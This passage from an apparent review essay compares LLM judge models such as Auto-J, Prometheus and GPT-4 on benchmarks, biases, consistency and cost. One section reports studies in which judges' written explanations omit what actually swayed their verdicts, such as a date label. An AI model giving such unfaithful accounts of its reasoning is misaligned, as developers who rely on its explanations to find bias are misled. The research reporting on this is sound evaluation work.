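Auto-J has its criteria built in, but Kim and colleagues designed Prometheus to use criteria supplied by the user. Prometheus takes an instruction, an answer to grade, a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It writes feedback and then a score. A company could ask, for instance, whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss, but somebody has to write the rubric and, for best results, the reference answer.

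GPT-4 generated almost all of Prometheus's training data. The team wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction it wrote five answers, each to fit a different preset score, with matching feedback. The resulting 100,000 graded answers were divided equally among the scores and kept to similar lengths, so that length wouldn't reveal the score. Auto-J's 960 examples are far fewer and less evenly balanced, but they contain real users' queries and real chatbots' failures.

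The results depend heavily on the test:

- **Against people.** On 45 items, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores. GPT-4's had 0.882 and ChatGPT's 0.392. With so few items, the margin of error on 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus and GPT-4 are level. The items left out coding and maths.
- **Feedback.** Crowd workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases. They most often rejected GPT-4's for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical.
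- **Against GPT-4.** On new items of the kind it was trained on, Prometheus had a correlation of 0.860 with the scores GPT-4 had been told to aim for. On MT-Bench its correlation with GPT-4's scores was only 0.473, though ChatGPT's was lower still at 0.275.

GPT-4 reached only 0.743 when it graded those training-style answers again, so the 0.860 mostly shows that Prometheus learned how its data were made. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it was natural for their model to win on them.

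The first and last results are also hard to reconcile. If two judges have correlations of 0.897 and 0.882 with the same human scores, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.58, but on MT-Bench as a whole it was 0.473. The 45 items must therefore have been easier or more familiar than MT-Bench, and the high correlation with human scores probably doesn't extend to ordinary questions, least of all to maths and code.

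The Prometheus and Auto-J results seem to conflict on whether writing reasons improves a judge. A verdict-only Auto-J did just as well, but when Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without feedback, its correlation on its own test fell from 0.860 to 0.668. The tasks differ, since a judge giving absolute scores needs a sense of what a 3 means, and the feedback may teach that. But on Vicuna Bench, 80 questions from outside the training data, the correlation fell only from 0.457 to 0.413, which could be chance. The large benefit appeared only on Prometheus's own test, where GPT-4 had written the feedback to fit the score. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlations on both tests further, to 0.642 and 0.349.

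### Whether the reasons help, and whether they are real

Li and colleagues wanted critiques partly so that people could take part in evaluation. The best evidence that critiques influence people is still Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, in which experts who read GPT-4's reasoning were willing to change about a third of the votes that differed from its verdict. The study's figures imply that in at least 41% of these cases an expert found the reasoning reasonable but kept the original vote, so the experts weren't simply deferring to GPT-4. To tell whether the reasoning helped the experts or only persuaded them, the researchers would have needed to show some of them an equally fluent case for the wrong answer.

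The evidence that good critiques help models is firmer. Sun and colleagues ranked pairs of critiques with their claim-by-claim method, then had GPT-4 revise answers using either the better or the worse critique. Both GPT-4 and human judges found that the better critiques led to better revisions. A critique full of invented faults is therefore likely to do some harm when a developer acts on it.

A critique can also be accurate without being the reason for the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by labelling one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapping the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" answer, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, again with no mention of the date.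 Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date about half the time on factual questions, but the date swayed them just as much. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had found the same omission in an earlier experiment. These models are now old, and each test used only 100 pairs, but the largest shifts are far too big to be noise.

Stated reasons can be true even if they leave out an influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it. Even so, a developer who reads a judge's explanations to look for bias would have missed this one almost entirely.

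Explicit criteria, which Li and colleagues used to get better judgments out of GPT-4, may not help here. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open judges pairs of near-identical summaries, falsely labelled by the kind of system that wrote them, and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. Telling them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely changed that rate (76–82%), but making them first write notes quoting their evidence, and then score only from those notes, cut it to 5–22%. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no margins of error, but the effect is large. Auto-J's format for comparing answers also puts the reasons before the verdict, but it doesn't require quotations or prevent the model from writing reasons to suit a preference it already has.

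Checking only the verdict won't catch bad reasons either. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgments that both correctly prefer the same answer. One identifies the calculation error in the other answer, while the second accepts the wrong result and chooses the preferred answer largely for its presentation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes rewarding a judge in training only when both its verdict and its reasons match people's. Li and colleagues filtered the pairwise data by verdict alone, so a GPT-4 comparison that reached the human choice through bad reasoning went into Auto-J's training set as a good example.

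## Tests by other researchers

Li and colleagues took Auto-J's training pairs and most of its test pairs from the same collections, so its test score might not carry over to other data. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by running Auto-J, Prometheus, PandaLM and JudgeLM on one another's tests. All four are fine-tuned judges, which are general models trained further for judging alone.

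### Auto-J on its rivals' tests

The first three columns show the percentage of pairs on which a judge matched the label, and the last shows its correlation with the reference scores. Prometheus grades single answers, so to test it on pairs, Huang and colleagues had it score each answer and then compared the two scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
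|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |

Auto-J generalized best of the four judges. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and it was the only one to do reasonably well at both comparing and scoring responses, probably because Li and colleagues had trained it on both. Its size may explain part of its lead over the two smaller judges.

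Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4's score on Auto-J's test as 56.9%, while Li and colleagues had measured 62.3%. Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues used the November version. Different prompts could account for the gap of about 75 pairs. However, GPT-3.5 scored 42.7% in both papers, which suggests that the procedures were similar, unless Huang and colleagues reused the older figure. If the procedures matched, the newer GPT-4 was a worse judge on this test, and anyone who switched to it midway through a project would have had trouble comparing results. This fits the complaint about changing versions but doesn't prove it.

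Auto-J did much worse on longer conversations. On MT-Bench's two-turn questions, its judgments matched people's 51.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4, 55.2% for PandaLM and 53.2% for Prometheus. Auto-J had not been trained for this task, because Li and colleagues had kept only the first turn of each conversation in its training data.

Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to assess a single aspect of an answer, such as whether it invents facts (the HaluEval sets), is toxic (ToxicChat) or is unsafe (SALAD-Bench). They compared the results with those from Auto-J's ordinary prompt, which names no aspect. On HaluEval and ToxicChat, naming the aspect lowered Auto-J's accuracy by less than 1.5 points each time. Huang and colleagues concluded that Auto-J had lost its general ability to follow instructions.

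Auto-J can make some use of criteria it is given. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge compares two answers, naming the aspect raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, though GPT-4 still did far better, at 98.8%. Auto-J's weakness in using criteria probably comes partly from Li and colleagues' decision to leave them out of its input, which gave the model no practice at reading them.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges with worked examples added to the prompt, and Auto-J's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 72.2% to 68.4%. They criticize Auto-J for this drop, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than their other results, because GPT-4's accuracy fell further, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

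### When the worse answer looks better

Auto-J's worst results came on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. In four of its five parts, the incorrect answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent.

| Part of LLMBar | Auto-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 21.7 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 76.6 |
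| Manual | 23.9 | 75.0 |

Auto-J preferred the wrong answer more than half the time on three of the four adversarial parts, which is worse than guessing. The other fine-tuned judges did about as badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it, but GPT-4 also learned to write fluent text and did far better.

Auto-J's training data are a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues kept only the GPT-4 judgments that matched human votes. This made the data cleaner in one way, but it may also have partly favored judgments based on surface form, which alone can predict about two thirds of such votes on MT-Bench.

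A developer who used such a judge to train another model would risk teaching that model to write attractive answers that ignore the request.

### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues mainly argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a model that can sort one kind of input into a few labels and do little else. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. Two were versions of Vicuna-7B, one that wrote out its judgments and one that produced only a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and also produced only a label or score.

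| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The released judge | 82.4 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna, written judgment | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, label or score | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, label or score | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.84 |

DeBERTa matched the much larger models on three tests, but on Auto-J's test it barely beat a judge that always answers "tie" (26.8%). It may not have seen enough of the answers, because it reads at most 512 tokens (word pieces) and many of Auto-J's test items are longer. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that Auto-J's task needs a real language model.

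The two Vicunas are a fairer comparison, and they differ by only 11 of the 1,392 pairs in Auto-J's test. This agrees with the result from Li and colleagues' own verdict-only model.

Auto-J may well work like a classifier when it picks a winner, but "task-specific" fits it less well, because it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test without training on PandaLM's data. A classifier can generalise if its training examples are varied enough. The claim that a judge is a task-specific classifier is stronger for Prometheus, which did very well on its own test and poorly on the rest.

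### Hard questions with checkable answers

Human votes are a poor guide to which of two long mathematical arguments is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *JudgeBench* from exam, logic, maths and coding questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs has one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so style and length reveal little about which is right.

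Auto-J scored 36.6% overall, with 40.3% on knowledge, 29.6% on reasoning, 44.6% on maths and 28.6% on coding. Tan and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under that rule, a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. This makes it misleading for them to describe Auto-J's overall score as well below random guessing, which they put at 50%.

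Auto-J gave inconsistent verdicts on 153 of the 350 pairs (43.7%). It was right on 128 of the remaining 197, or about 65% (slightly less if some of those 128 paired a correct verdict with a tie), which is better than chance. Its larger problem was that its verdicts on hard questions often depended on the order of the answers. In its own test, this had happened on only about a sixth of the pairs.

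GPT-4o didn't do well either, scoring 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems, at least overall. A small judge limited by its problem-solving ability can't easily make up for that by learning to write better critiques.

### General models have overtaken the trained judges

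Training a model to judge usually makes it better at judging. On JudgeBench, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it started from, scored 40.9%. But newer general models improved faster. The best trained judge scored 57.4%, while DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, scored 73.1% with only a prompt.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a similar pattern in consistency. They had judges compare answers of similar quality in both orders and measured how often the verdicts differed. Five of six trained judges were more consistent than the models they started from. The best of them, from Skywork, was inconsistent on 44% of pairs, compared with 57% for its base model. But Qwen3-4B, a newer open model with half as many parameters and no special training as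 a judge, was inconsistent on only 39%.

Feng and colleagues did not test Auto-J. Consistency also does not show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

A third comparison had a similar result but was less fair to the trained judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that Qwen2.5 7B did better than Prometheus 2 in seven of eight categories, mostly about harmful or unwanted content. They asked for yes-or-no verdicts, which Prometheus 2 had not been trained to give, and they acknowledge that the lack of reference answers may also have hurt it. One person labelled all 534 items.

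The researchers also read the judges' explanations. Up to 98% of those by GPT-4o and QwQ, an open 32-billion-parameter model, were high quality, compared with 80–86% for Qwen2.5 7B. An open model can therefore give good written reasons without being specially trained as a judge, though this check covered fairly simple verdicts.

The largest recent comparison is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 general models in March and April 2026 and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

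κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 (0.72) and gpt-oss 120B (0.69) scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.61) and GPT-4o (0.31), but lower than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.88) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.84). Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, so the order could change with it on. They also scored JudgeBench differently from Tan and colleagues, so these figures can't be compared with Auto-J's 36.6%.

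LLMBar gives a rough idea of how much small open models have improved. Auto-J was right on about 36% of the pairs when the five parts are weighted by size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, 62% for Qwen3-4B and 90% for GLM-5.1. The prompts differed, but Qwen3-1.7B, a general model with about an eighth of Auto-J's parameters, would probably be the safer choice on this kind of pair.

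Li and colleagues were right that an open judge could replace GPT-4 as it stood in 2023. This became possible mostly because open general models improved, rather than because of training on a few thousand judgments.

### Steady verdicts can still be wrong

MT-Bench can no longer measure much of this progress. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, whose kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

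They warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48 and attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If three labels are equally likely, a kappa of 0.48 means raw agreement of about 65% (0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67). The rest of the gap, from 65% to 85%, probably arises because their percentages leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 already agreed with experts about 65% of the time in 2023, and the experts agreed with one another no more often, so disagreement among the people who voted seems to limit how well the newer judges can score.

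Position bias now varies greatly among models. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Whether a model is open doesn't predict its bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they reran it, so repeating a test would not have revealed its bias.

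In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reports that position bias is negligible in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. This result differs from that of Norman and colleagues, possibly because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can declare a tie, while they used real pairs. Developers who compare real answers should still try both orders.

Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and lists to the one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Auto-J was not among the judges, but its criteria for planning explicitly reward headings and bullet points, so it could easily share this bias.

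In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers in ways that should not change their grade. On most of their benchmarks, adding blank lines, spaces or indents changed four judges' grades more than paraphrasing did. None of the judges was reliable on every benchmark, though the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick tended to do best and cost far less to run than the others. The ranking is tentative because Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark.

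In Feng and colleagues' study, human verdicts on closely matched answers also disagreed across the two orders 33% of the time, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (25%) but better than most of the other models. The human figure includes ordinary differences of opinion, because different people judged the two orders, whereas each model judged both.

### Cost, version changes and opacity

Cost was the most pressing of the 2023 complaints, but it is now a much weaker one. Soumik's best set-up called Gemini 2.5 Flash twice per pair, once in each order, and cost about 0.1 cents per pair. It matched human votes on MT-Bench 71.0% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did at about 15 times the price. Kim and colleagues priced their GPT-4 judgments at over $2,000 in 2023, and the same number of judgments at 0.1 cents each would cost $16.

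Feng and colleagues put the cost of a full run of 19,500 judgments at under $7 with a cheap commercial model. The strongest judges cost more. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and gpt-oss 120B cost 15 cents, so reading a 2,000-token comparison cost about 1 cent with Opus and 0.03 cents with gpt-oss. Large studies can still be expensive, but few teams would now need to train their own judge to save money.

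The evidence for the complaint about version changes is stronger. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but made almost no difference on PandaLM's test (78% and 77%). No judge was best on all four of their datasets. A score therefore means little without the name of the model that produced it, and scores from different judges can't safely be compared.

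They also found that accuracy barely differed between successive releases of one company's model, from MiniMax M2 to M2.7. This is mildly reassuring for people who rent a judge, but they measured only the net change. Two versions could disagree on many pairs and still be right equally often, so a developer comparing two similar chatbots might get a different winner from each version.

Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change hosted models without notice, though they did not repeat their tests later to measure this. A general-purpose open model avoids the problem just as well as Auto-J does.

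Closed models also still cause practical problems. Norman and colleagues could not check whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, because most providers don't reveal the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Huang and colleagues could use this information with Auto-J. They measured how spread out its word probabilities were, subtracted the same measure for the model it was trained from, and had GPT-4 judge the half of cases where Auto-J was less confident. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.1% to 77.2%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 reached alone, for half the API bill.

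Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models because the company's content filters blocked the harmful text the researchers wanted graded. Using an open model doesn't fully solve this problem, since Llama 3.3 70B also refused some items.

Later work by the Auto-J authors shows these trade-offs in practice. Li, Sun, Zhao and Pengfei Liu wrote *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) with two new co-authors. Pengfei Liu then returned to judging in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), which ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers. For the reference verdicts, the three authors used GPT-4o, a closed model, and asked it to name the better answer without giving reasons.

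The researchers used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. Most of the 15 models they ranked were open-weight, partly because companies update and withdraw closed models. They discarded 58.3% of GPT-4o's comparisons on one set of questions and 50.7% on another because its verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers.
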